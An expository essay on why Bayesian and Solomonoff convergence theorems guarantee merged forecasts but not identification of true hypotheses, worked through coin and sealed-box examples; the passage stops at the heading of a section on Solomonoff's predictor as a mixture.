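# Why Bayesian and Solomonoff convergence guarantees concern predictions, not hypotheses

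## What a Bayesian learner predicts and what it believes about causes

A Bayesian learner spreads its confidence over several candidate explanations and shifts that confidence as observations come in. Under fairly mild conditions, its forecasts of what it will observe next approach the true probabilities. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one result of this kind in 1962, about two learners whose forecasts merge, and Ray Solomonoff proved another for a learner that considers every computable explanation at once.

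The convergence theorems for Bayesian learners concern forecasts of the data the learner sees. They do not show that a learner with enough data finds out how the world works, because it can get all of those forecasts right while remaining unsure, or even badly wrong, about what produces the data. Examples with one or two coins can show how this happens.

### Hypotheses, weights and forecasts

Suppose a learner observes a sequence of symbols $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$, such as coin tosses or daily weather reports. The process that produces this sequence is the mechanism, and it may have parts that never show up in the data. The true distribution $\mu$ gives the probability that the mechanism produces each possible sequence.

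The learner does not know $\mu$. What it has is a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is a candidate account of how the sequence arises, and it assigns a probability $\nu(x_{1:n})$ to every possible stretch of data $x_{1:n} = x_1 \ldots x_n$. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes $w_\nu$ for the prior weight of a hypothesis, meaning the learner's confidence in it before any data arrive. Averaging the hypotheses' probabilities with these weights gives the mixture,

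$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(x_{1:n}),$$

which is the probability that the learner itself gives to the data. Once the data are in, Bayes' rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight:

$$w_\nu(x_{1:n}) = \frac{w_\nu \, \nu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}.$$

So a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. The forecast of the next symbol is again an average, this time with the posterior weights:

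$$\xi(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(x_{1:n}) \, \nu(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

The learner can do all this one symbol at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next symbol, as in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*.

There is a shorter version for comparing two hypotheses, A and B. Dividing Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B cancels the mixture and leaves

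$$\frac{w_A(x_{1:n})}{w_B(x_{1:n})} = \frac{A(x_{1:n})}{B(x_{1:n})} \times \frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last factor is the prior odds. The factor between them is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data were under A and under B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence influences the comparison only through this ratio. This settles the case of the sealed box below.

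### A coin with two possible biases

A coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.8, and the learner initially considers the two equally likely. It therefore gives heads a probability of 0.65 on the first toss, the average of the two. The coin then lands heads in eight of ten tosses.

Any particular order of eight heads and two tails has probability $0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098$ if the bias is 0.5, and $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.00671$ if it is 0.8. The likelihood ratio is about 6.87 in favour of 0.8. (Each head multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the order of the tosses makes no difference.) The prior odds were even, which makes the posterior odds 6.87 to 1 as well, and the posterior weight on 0.8 comes to

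$$\frac{0.00671}{0.00671 + 0.00098} \approx 0.87.$$

That leaves about 0.13 on the fair coin. The forecast of heads on the eleventh toss is

$$0.87 \times 0.8 + 0.13 \times 0.5 \approx 0.76.$$

The forecast of 0.76 for heads summarizes the learner's uncertainty. It is not an opinion about any actual coin, since neither of the two candidate coins lands heads with that probability. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) even allows for an agent who forecasts with a mixture without believing that any model in it is literally true.

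With more tosses, the uncertainty goes away. If the coin really has bias 0.8 and lands heads 80 times in 100, the odds for 0.8 rise to more than 200 million to one, and the forecast is practically 0.8. A lopsided prior does little to prevent this. The *Inductive Logic* entry compares a fair coin with one that lands heads three times in four, after 72 heads in 100 tosses. A learner who initially considered the fair coin a hundred times as plausible as the biased one now considers it about 0.006 times as plausible.

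In this example, the learner's forecasts improve because the weight moves onto the right hypothesis, so it learns to predict by learning the truth. The two don't always go together, but readers can easily assume they do because most textbook examples are like this one.

### A sealed box with one coin or two

Now take a sealed box that prints a 0 or a 1 every second. Under hypothesis A, the box contains one fair coin, tosses it, and prints 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Under hypothesis B, it contains two fair coins, tosses both, and prints 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The learner sees only the printed bits. The coins themselves are latent variables, quantities that figure in a hypothesis without ever appearing in the data. (A teaching example from the Oxford University Phonetics Laboratory's *Coin-Toss Models* has the same shape: somebody behind a curtain tosses one or more coins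 and calls out only the results.)

Two fair coins match half the time, whatever happened on earlier tosses, so every string of $n$ bits has probability $(1/2)^n$ under both A and B. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 however many bits the learner sees, and the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. Statisticians call such hypotheses observationally equivalent. The learner's forecast for every bit, including the first, is 1/2, which is correct.

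Suppose next that someone opens the box and glues the first coin to heads. If A is true, the box now prints 1 forever. If B is true, the box prints 1 whenever the other coin lands heads, so it goes on printing fair bits as if nothing had happened. A learner who puts weight $w$ on A has to average these two answers:

| | Chance of a 1, box left alone | Chance of a 1, first coin glued to heads |
|---|---|---|
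| Hypothesis A (one coin) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hypothesis B (two coins) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Learner with weight $w$ on A | 1/2 | $(1 + w)/2$ |

A learner who starts with $w = 0.9$ assigns probability 0.95 to the glued box printing a 1, while one who starts with $w = 0.1$ assigns 0.55. Both make the same predictions for every bit the untouched box prints, and seeing more of those bits will never bring their predictions about the glued box closer together.

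The tie between A and B requires only one of B's two coins to be exactly fair. If both landed heads with probability 0.6, they would match 52% of the time, and several thousand bits would normally be enough to tell the hypotheses apart. But as long as the second coin is fair, the first can have any bias and the pair still matches exactly half the time. (Gluing a coin to heads gives it the most extreme bias possible, which is why B's output is still 50/50.) So the learner cannot tell A from a whole family of two-coin mechanisms.

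A learner who became more confident in A while watching fair bits would be making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard updating rule as preserving certain ratios of confidence: if new evidence is true in two possibilities, it cannot distinguish them, so someone who was twice as confident in one should stay twice as confident in it.

The learner lacks an experiment that would distinguish A from B. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* counts two hypotheses as differing in empirical content if they give some outcome different probabilities under some possible conditions. A and B differ in this sense because gluing the coin is a possible condition. If somebody glued it, a single 0 would refute A, and ten 1s in a row would multiply the odds for A by 1,024. But the observed sequence contains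 no such episode, and a longer sequence of the same kind won't contain one either.

A learner's prior might reasonably favour A because one coin is simpler than two. Bayesians do defend such plausibility judgments, especially where evidence cannot distinguish the rival hypotheses, and the preference may even be wise. But it comes entirely from the prior, so if the box in fact holds two coins, the learner will keep giving the wrong answer about the glue with the same confidence.

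### Three promises a theorem might make

Someone who proves that a Bayesian learner "converges to the truth" could have proved any of three different things.

The most modest guarantee is that the mixture's probabilities for the observed sequence approach those of $\mu$. Much of the theory explicitly aims at this. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) names predictive accuracy as the primary concern in judging a mixture, and Hutter writes of the predictive setting that "we are not interested in identifying the true environment". *The Bounded Bayesian* includes the result that if one of the models is correct, then with probability 1 each model's posterior weight converges to a limit. That limit need not be 0 or 1, and in the box it is the prior weight.

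Identification is the stronger guarantee that the posterior converges to the true hypothesis. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the conditions for the classic result, Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949. The data must be independent draws from a distribution $P_\theta$ with an unknown parameter $\theta$, and different values of $\theta$ must give different distributions. Then, for every true value outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero, the posterior concentrates around that value. Miller explains this in two steps. An infinite run of data reveals $P_\theta$ through the long-run frequencies, and $P_\theta$ then determines $\theta$ because no other value gives the same distribution. In the sealed box, a learner can learn the distribution perfectly from the frequencies but has no way to infer the parameter from it.

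Critics also object to the exceptions Doob's theorem allows. A learner who starts out certain of one wrong value never finds the truth, yet still satisfies the theorem, because the prior gives every other value probability zero. Miller accepts this objection for badly chosen priors but replies that in many ordinary models a well-spread prior makes the exceptions negligible, though one still cannot tell whether any given value is among them. The dispute is real, but it does not apply to the box, where the learner cannot find the truth even with the most widely spread prior.

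A learner can also identify only part of the true hypothesis. The philosopher Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines a learner who must work out from tosses alone whether a coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but carry no information about the denomination, so a learner that began with all six combinations equally likely ends up sure of the bias but still assigns each denomination a probability of one third. Belot notes that Bayesian agents are willing to admit that they may fail at a problem of this type. In the box example, too, the learner's posterior accurately reflects its ignorance, but seeing this requires looking at the weights as well as the forecasts.

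The remaining promise is correct answers to what-if questions, such as "What would the box print if the first coin were glued?" These questions concern an action or condition that the observed sequence does not contain. People usually want such answers from an explanation, and they matter for AI systems meant to supply explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would produce a posterior over explanatory theories and answer hypothetical questions, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the predictor at its centre. If a guarantee for such a system covered only its forecasts of familiar data, a doctor asking about an untried drug could not rely on that guarantee. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for AI in science, between running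 a mechanism to get predictions and discovering the mechanism.

A learner that has identified the true hypothesis may still be unable to answer what-if questions, depending on how much a hypothesis contains. Hutter treats hypotheses, models and environments as the same thing, a probability distribution over sequences. On that definition A and B are a single hypothesis, "fair bits", and a learner whose only hypothesis is this one has identified the truth from the start. It still can't answer the question about the glue, because a distribution over printed bits contains nothing about coins.

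A learner also doesn't always need to identify the box to answer a what-if question. For example, someone might ask what the box would print if the second coin, supposing there is one, were glued to heads. The bits would stay fair in either case, because A has no second coin and B's first coin would still land either way with equal probability. The learner can correctly answer 1/2 without knowing which box it is watching.

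## Two observers of one sequence: the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The sealed box is a simple example of a general result. In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins considered two people who watch the same sequence, start with different opinions about it and update by Bayes' rule. They proved that, under a single condition on the starting opinions, the two people's forecasts merge, meaning that they grow arbitrarily close. This is a very strong result for forecasts, because the data can depend on their own past in any way and the forecasts can concern events arbitrarily far ahead. It has no counterpart for hypotheses, and the proof makes it fairly easy to see why.

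### The condition and the guarantee

Let one observer be the learner, whose probabilities for sequences are the mixture $\xi$, and let the other be somebody who knows the true distribution $\mu$. (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, describe this reading alongside the original one, in which both observers merely have opinions.) After $n$ symbols, each of them has a probability for every event $E$ in the rest of the sequence. The largest gap between those probabilities is

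$$d_n = \sup_E \left| \mu(E \mid x_{1:n}) - \xi(E \mid x_{1:n}) \right|.$$

When $d_n = 0$, the two assign the same probability to every future event, and when $d_n = 1$, the learner gives probability zero to something that is certain to happen. The event $E$ might be "the next toss lands heads" or "the next thousand tosses include a run of twenty heads". It can also be a claim about the whole infinite future, such as "in the long run exactly 80% of the tosses land heads".

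The theorem assumes that $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\xi$, meaning that any event with probability zero under $\xi$ also has probability zero under $\mu$. If this holds, then $d_n \to 0$ with $\mu$-probability 1.

A learner can satisfy this condition and still start with bad forecasts. It may give probability 0.01 to an event whose true probability is 0.99, as long as it doesn't give it zero. A mixture $\xi$ satisfies the condition if the true distribution $\mu$ is one of its hypotheses and has positive prior weight $w_\mu$, even one in a billion, because $\xi(E) \geq w_\mu\,\mu(E)$ for every event $E$.

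Later work distinguishes strong merging, which Blackwell and Dubins proved, from weak merging. In strong merging, the gap between the two observers' predictions closes for all future events at once, including those that take infinitely long to resolve. Weak merging only requires the gap to close for the near future, typically the next symbol.

The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two observers of a coin, a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist who gives it 8/9. Each has a prior spread over all possible biases. Over 80 sequences, each with a coin bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average gap between the observers is still 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The gap closes most slowly for coins that land heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist's prior gives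 such biases almost no weight. The gap can also grow temporarily. In another of the lecture's examples, with five possible states of the world, the expected gap rises from 0.2 to 0.233 after one observation and falls to zero after the next.

### The ratio behind the proof

The standard proof follows a single number, the ratio of the true probability of the data so far to the learner's probability for them:

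$$Z_n = \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}.$$

Suppose the learner works out what it expects this ratio to be after one more symbol. It weights each possible symbol $a$ by its own forecast and gets

$$\sum_a \xi(a \mid x_{1:n}) \, \frac{\mu(x_{1:n}a)}{\xi(x_{1:n}a)} = \sum_a \frac{\mu(x_{1:n}a)}{\xi(x_{1:n})} = Z_n.$$

So under the learner's own probabilities, the expected next value always equals the present value. A process with this property is called a martingale, and Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability 1. We write $Z_\infty$ for the limit.

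Absolute continuity now does two jobs. It makes $Z_\infty$ a proper density, so that anyone who knows $\xi$ and $Z_\infty$ can recover the true probability of every event, including events about the complete infinite sequence. It also makes $Z_\infty$ greater than zero with true probability 1. As QuantEcon shows, the gap between the two forecasts is then

$$d_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_{1:n}\big]}{2 Z_n}.$$

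The numerator is the distance the learner expects between the ratio's current value and its limit, and it goes to zero. If the truth is one of the hypotheses, this step is short because the ratio is at most $1/w_\mu$. Otherwise the proof cuts the ratio off at some large value and shows that the part above the cutoff doesn't matter in the limit. Since the denominator approaches a positive number, $d_n$ also goes to zero.

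The same ratio also gives the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis is

$$w_\mu(x_{1:n}) = w_\mu \, Z_n.$$

For the forecasts to merge, $Z_n$ only has to converge to a positive limit. The learner identifies the truth only if that limit is $1/w_\mu$, the largest value $Z_n$ can take, and the proof does not show that it is. In the sealed box, the learner's forecasts are correct from the start, so $Z_n$ always equals 1 and the posterior stays equal to the prior.

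### Statements that the sequence does not settle

The theorem represents the learner only by $\xi$, a distribution over sequences. Someone who starts with weight 0.9 on the one-coin box and someone who starts with 0.1 have the same $\xi$, so they count as the same observer in the theorem. Their disagreement about the coins does not affect $d_n$, because $d_n$ compares only the probabilities of events in the sequence.

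Another classic result, Lévy's zero-one law, does apply to beliefs. As data come in, the learner's probability for any statement $H$ to which it assigns one, whether about the sequence, a latent variable or which hypothesis is true, converges to the probability it would give $H$ after seeing the complete infinite sequence. If the complete sequence determines whether $H$ is true, the limit is 1 when $H$ is true and 0 when it is false, which gives the law its name. Otherwise, Lévy's more general convergence theorem still guarantees a limit, but it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

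Philosophers often call the zero-one law "convergence to the truth". Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state that it assumes complete evidence, meaning that the observations eventually settle every event of interest. This assumption is reasonable for "the coin favours heads" but fails for "the box contains two coins".

They also report an objection from the philosopher Clark Glymour that the law gives success probability 1 only under the learner's own probabilities, so it shows that Bayesians are certain of reaching the truth but not that they will reach it. The objection does not apply to a learner that gives the truth positive weight, because whatever that learner is certain of also has true probability 1. But this does not help the learner with statements that the sequence does not settle.

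One of Nielsen and Stewart's examples shows that two people can make the same forecasts and still disagree sharply about a hypothesis. They give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to some claim $G$, and both regard a certain coin as fair and unconnected with $G$. Both therefore give probability 1/2 to the statement "either $G$ is true and the coin lands heads, or $G$ is false and it lands tails". Then the coin lands heads, which makes the statement equivalent to $G$, and their probabilities for it move to 0.1 and 0.9. They now disagree sharply about a statement on which they had agreed exactly, although they made identical forecasts of the toss, saw the same result and updated on it correctly. If nothing they observe later bears on $G$, this disagreement will persist while their forecasts of the coin continue to match.

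The statistician Philip Dawid named a related convergence result "Jeffreys's law" after a 1938 remark by Harold Jeffreys. According to Jeffreys, once a law has fitted a large body of data, the probability of a further inference from it "approaches certainty whether the law is true or not". Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, quotes the remark along with Dawid's admission that he was distorting its meaning somewhat. The remark still describes the situation of a learner with merged forecasts rather well.

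### A posterior stuck at 1/11

In the sealed box, no data could have distinguished the hypotheses. Learners can also remain uncertain between hypotheses that make different predictions, if those predictions differ only briefly. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) construct an example with two hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s. Under the true hypothesis, the first symbol is a 1 with some small probability, say 0.1. Under the rival, it is certain to be a 1. Both hypotheses treat all later symbols as tosses of a fair coin.

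Suppose the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2 and the first symbol turns out to be a 1. The posterior weight of the truth is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09.$$

Every later symbol has probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio never changes and the posterior stays at 1/11. The learner still gives the correct probability to every event after the first symbol, so $d_n$ is zero from then on.

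| First symbol | True chance | Truth's posterior from then on | Forecast for each later symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1/2 (correct) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1/11 | 1/2 (correct) |

So the learner identifies the truth with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it ends up favoring the wrong hypothesis by ten to one. Its later forecasts are the same in both cases, so they don't reveal which one happened. The difference would show if someone asked the learner how likely a 1 would be if the process were restarted. A learner that favors the wrong hypothesis would answer $\frac{1}{11} \times 0.1 + \frac{10}{11} \times 1 \approx 0.92$, while the correct answer is 0.1.

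Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the posterior weight of the truth stays above $\delta$ times its prior weight forever, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The proof uses the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, whose expected value never rises when the data come from the truth. In the example, the inverse starts at 2 and then moves to 1 with probability 0.9 or to 11 with probability 0.1, which again averages 2. A non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. The bound holds however the data depend on the past, and Bengio and colleagues base the harm estimates in the same paper on it.

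The stuck-posterior example shows that this bound is nearly the best possible. If the truth starts with a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5, a first symbol of 1 lowers its weight to about 0.00101, almost exactly a tenth of the prior, and this happens with probability 0.1. A learner that gives the truth positive weight can therefore be confident that it will never abandon the truth altogether, but it may still give the truth very little weight forever.

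### When the true hypothesis wins

The learner often does find the truth, as with the coin of bias 0.5 or 0.8. A rival's posterior odds against the truth go to zero with probability 1 under the true distribution exactly when the two are mutually singular, meaning that a complete infinite sequence would tell them apart with certainty.

This follows from how the likelihood ratio $\nu(x_{1:n})/\mu(x_{1:n})$ of a rival $\nu$ behaves as data arrive from $\mu$. By Lebesgue's decomposition theorem, $\nu$ is a mixture of two distributions, one absolutely continuous with respect to $\mu$ and one mutually singular with it. The likelihood ratio converges, and the average of its limit under $\mu$ equals the share of the absolutely continuous part. If that share is zero, the limit is zero and the rival's posterior weight tends to zero. If the share is positive, the limit is positive with some probability,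 and on those sequences the rival keeps some posterior weight forever. In the example of the stuck posterior, the share is 1, and the limit is 10 for sequences that begin with a 1 and 0 for those that begin with a 0.

When draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution, any two different distributions for a single draw give mutually singular distributions over infinite sequences. For example, the long-run frequency of heads is almost surely 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.8 for a coin of bias 0.8, so the frequency alone separates them. When the true bias is 0.8, each toss adds on average about 0.19 to the natural logarithm of the odds against the fair coin, which is why 100 tosses were enough for odds of more than 200 million to one. This average is the relative entropy between the two single-toss distributions.

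Doob's consistency theorem covers this case, and Lévy's law explains why it holds. The complete sequence determines whether every statement about the parameter is true, so the learner's beliefs about the parameter converge to the truth. The theorem allows exceptions, but together they have prior probability zero, so with a countable list of hypotheses, none with positive prior weight can be an exception. Bengio and colleagues apply the theorem to independent draws and a countable list of distinct distributions. If the true distribution has positive prior weight, then with probability 1 its posterior weight converges to 1, and from some point on exceeds that of every other distribution.

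If the draws are independent but their distribution changes over time, two hypotheses can assign different probabilities to every observation without being mutually singular. Suppose a series of measurements has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Under one hypothesis the mean is always 0, and under the other the $m$-th measurement has mean $2/m$. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani shows that, in cases like this, the two distributions are mutually singular if the differences add up to an infinite amount of evidence, and absolutely continuous in both directions if they don't. Here the total is finite, and the whole infinite series yields a likelihood ratio of only about 27 to 1, on a logarithmic average, in favour of the true hypothesis. With means of $2/\sqrt{m}$, which shrink more slowly, the evidence grows without limit and the learner identifies the true hypothesis. QuantEcon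 works through both versions.

If the true means are $2/m$, a learner whose only hypothesis is that they are all 0 has no true hypothesis to identify. Its forecasts will still merge with the truth, because absolute continuity holds.

### Uncountable classes and missing truths

Doob's theorem leaves more room for failure when the set of hypotheses is uncountable. Suppose a learner gives weight 1/2 to a fair coin and spreads the other 1/2 uniformly over all deterministic hypotheses, each of which fixes one infinite sequence of tosses in advance. Each deterministic hypothesis is mutually singular with the fair coin, and if the coin is fair, the data will almost surely refute any given one, usually within a few tosses. But each toss refutes only half of the surviving deterministic hypotheses, and together they assign exactly the same probabilities as the fair coin. The learner's weight on "the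 coin is fair" therefore stays at 1/2 forever.

In ordinary statistical models with finitely many parameters, the posterior usually concentrates around the true parameter. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this under smoothness conditions, with the posterior taking the shape of a bell curve that narrows as data accumulate. Models with infinitely many parameters are less reliable, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 for the simple-looking problem of estimating an unknown quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. For the errors, they used a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions. As QuantEcon summarizes their result, the posterior can fail to concentrate on the true value even though the prior covers the region containing it. Doob's theorem still holds, since the values where learning fails have prior probability zero,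 but the true value may be one of them. Bengio and colleagues restrict their result for independent draws to countable lists and describe the uncountable case as delicate.

With a continuum of hypotheses, the posterior can also succeed while strong merging fails. If the coin's bias is exactly 0.65, the sceptic's and the optimist's posteriors both close in on 0.65, and so do their forecasts of the next toss. Their forecasts therefore merge weakly with the truth, but they don't merge strongly. Each observer spreads its prior smoothly over all biases, so each gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.65, while the true probability of that event is 1. The gap $d_n$ between either observer and the truth therefore stays at 1, its maximum. In QuantEcon's simulation of such a coin, the two observers' forecasts of the next toss differ by only about one percentage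 point after 600 tosses, while the largest gap between them over all future events is still 0.23.

Giving zero weight to the true bias does little harm here because the prior still gives weight to the biases around it. The results are much worse when the hypotheses are few and far apart. Bengio and colleagues describe a learner who watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the biases are 0.8 and 0.2 with equal prior weights, each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so the posterior depends only on how many more heads than tails have appeared. Five more heads than tails give odds of 1,024 to 1 for 0.8.

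For a fair coin, that lead is a random walk, which wanders arbitrarily far in both directions and keeps returning to zero. After 10,000 tosses a typical lead is about 100 in either direction, and the learner then favours one of the two hypotheses at odds of around $10^{60}$ to 1. Later it favours the other just as strongly, and it keeps switching between them forever. The forecasts swing between about 0.8 and 0.2 without settling at 0.5, and the posterior doesn't converge either. Absolute continuity fails because the learner assigns probability zero to a long-run frequency of one half.

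The oscillation depends on the two candidates being equally far from the fair coin in relative entropy. If they were 0.8 and 0.3, the posterior would settle on 0.3, which is closer, and the learner would keep forecasting heads with probability 0.3.

### How much agreement the condition presupposes

Critics of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem mostly accept the mathematics but object to the condition of absolute continuity. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, the economists Miller and Sanchirico (1996) argue that this condition looks like a technicality but assumes most of the agreement that the theorem derives. They prove the theorem again using bets to make this clear.

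Suppose one observer is sure that a sequence consists of independent tosses with probability 0.5 of a 1, and another is sure that the probability is 0.6. They can agree on a bet in which, for each symbol, the second observer pays the first 11 dollars if it is a 0 and receives 9 dollars if it is a 1. The first expects to gain $0.5 \times 11 - 0.5 \times 9 = 1$ dollar per round, and the second expects to gain $0.6 \times 9 - 0.4 \times 11 = 1$ dollar per round. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of one dollar per round in the long run. Each therefore assigns probability 1 to an outcome to which the other assigns probability 0, which violates absolute continuity.

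Miller and Sanchirico show that a series of bets like this is possible whenever a disagreement keeps recurring at some fixed size. Two observers who satisfy the condition must therefore agree, before seeing any data, about every long-run average that either of them is certain of. Miller and Sanchirico find this implausible as a description of people. They suggest picturing all possible sequences as a tree that branches after every finite stretch of data. A prior over sequences is equivalent to one forecast at each branching point, and Bayes' rule only converts one description into the other. It does not require one person's forecasts far out in the tree to resemble another's.

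A prior that treats all binary sequences of a given length as equally likely is the fair-coin hypothesis, even though it looks neutral. Someone who holds it is certain that the long-run frequency will be one half, and no amount of data will change their mind.

Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Except in small spaces, no distribution has all others absolutely continuous with respect to it, so it isn't clear what a rational person's prior ought to be absolutely continuous with. They also work out what happens when the condition holds only in part. If two people give positive probability to the same finite stretches of data, and a share $\delta$ of the first person's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's, then the first person must give probability $\delta$ to their forecasts merging and probability $1 - \delta$ to the gap between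 them going to 1.

For example, suppose the true process first chooses a coin, which is fair with probability 0.7 and has bias 0.8 with probability 0.3, and a learner considers only the fair coin. The learner's forecasts merge with the true ones with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 the gap between them approaches its maximum.

The philosopher John Earman, though sceptical of merging theorems, considered in defence of science the idea that a shared view of what has probability zero may be part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to begging the question, because if such agreement is part of the definition of a scientific community, one can no longer ask whether real communities have it.

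Absolute continuity can't simply be dropped, however. Pomatto and colleagues note that it is essentially necessary for strong merging, as well as sufficient in the usual theory, which assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive events. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference don't require this assumption, and Pomatto and colleagues show that without it, absolute continuity isn't always enough. Two distributions can then agree on every finite stretch of data and still disagree about the infinite future. A person whose opinion is an average of two such distributions satisfies absolute continuity with respect to each of them but merges with neither, because any data the person sees support both equally. This is much like the sealed box, except that here the forecasts also fail to converge.

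The condition is easier to satisfy for someone designing a learner than for someone describing people, because the designer can choose the prior. A mixture over a countable list of hypotheses satisfies the condition for every hypothesis on the list, and Solomonoff's predictor uses such a mixture over all computable hypotheses. Miller and Sanchirico anticipate this approach and object that it moves the problem to the choice of the list. They have a point, but the list can be very long, and people can at least discuss the assumption that it contains the truth. That assumption seems better suited to designing a learner than to their question of whether independent people will come to agree.

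Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, also study a weaker requirement, in which forecasts must be good only for the near future, and only at almost all times instead of at every time from some point on. They find many cases in which a learner meets this requirement without absolute continuity, for instance when its distribution is suitably spread around the truth. Meeting it would normally be enough for a learner whose job is to predict what comes next.

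*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) removes the condition by changing the conclusion. Vladimir Vovk gives the example of two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. Each forecaster gives one event a probability of one in a million and the other zero, but they disagree about which is which. The disagreement is tiny, but the symmetric version of the classical theorem does not apply because it requires agreement on what has probability zero. Vovk therefore introduces a third player, Sceptic, who starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster, bets at the odds the forecasters offer and may never go into debt. He proves that Sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts merge strongly or Sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster. He makes no assumption about a true distribution.

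Sceptic's strategy is to bet against both forecasters at once whenever their forecasts differ by enough. If one always forecasts heads with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.8, Sceptic can place bets that multiply the product of the two stakes by 1/0.9 on every toss, whichever way the coin lands. After 100 tosses the product is above 37,000, so Sceptic has at least 194 times the original stake against one of them. Vovk notes that his theorem, like the one it generalizes, is purely asymptotic and gives no estimate of how long the forecasts may take to merge.

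This answers much of the complaint about absolute continuity for forecasts, but none of it for hypotheses. Two learners who disagree about the coins in the sealed box still offer the same correct odds on every bit, so Sceptic can't expect to profit by betting against either. To exploit their disagreement, Sceptic would have to bet on what the box prints after someone glues the first coin to heads, and the observed sequence never settles that bet.

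## Solomonoff's universal predictor

To make a learner's forecasts merge with the truth, a designer has to include the truth in the learner's list of hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that contains everything a computer can calculate. In 1978 he proved that if some program can compute the true probabilities, the learner's total forecast error never exceeds a fixed limit that depends on the program's length, even if the learner never finds that program.

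### Weighing programs by their length

Solomonoff's predictor is built on a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, describes the version now in use, a monotone machine. It reads its program from left to right, one bit at a time, writes its output from left to right, and can never change a symbol it has already written. The predictor $M$ gives the data $x$ the total weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

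$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

$U$ is the computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the star means that more output may follow $x$. The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which $x$ is complete, so it doesn't count the same program again with extra bits on the end. The forecast for the next symbol $a$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

Tossing a fair coin for each bit of a program produces $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. So $M(x)$ is also the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$ when its program consists of random bits.

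A toy machine with three kinds of program shows how the sum works. If the program starts with 0, the machine copies all later program bits to the output. If it starts with 10, the machine prints zeros forever, and if it starts with 11, it prints ones forever. The data 00000 can come from the two-bit program 10, with weight 1/4, or the six-bit copying program 000000, with weight 1/64, so the total is 17/64. The same sum for six zeros is 33/128. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the probability of another zero, 33/34, or about 0.97. If the fifth symbol had been a 1, only a copying program could have produced the data, and the probability of a zero would have been 1/2 at every later step.

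A real universal computer also has programs that print $x$ and then nothing more. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) points out that this makes $M(x0) + M(x1)$ smaller than $M(x)$, so the forecasts for the next symbol add up to slightly less than 1. Functions with this kind of shortfall are called semimeasures. One can rescale the forecasts or treat the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends.

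### The same predictor as a mixture

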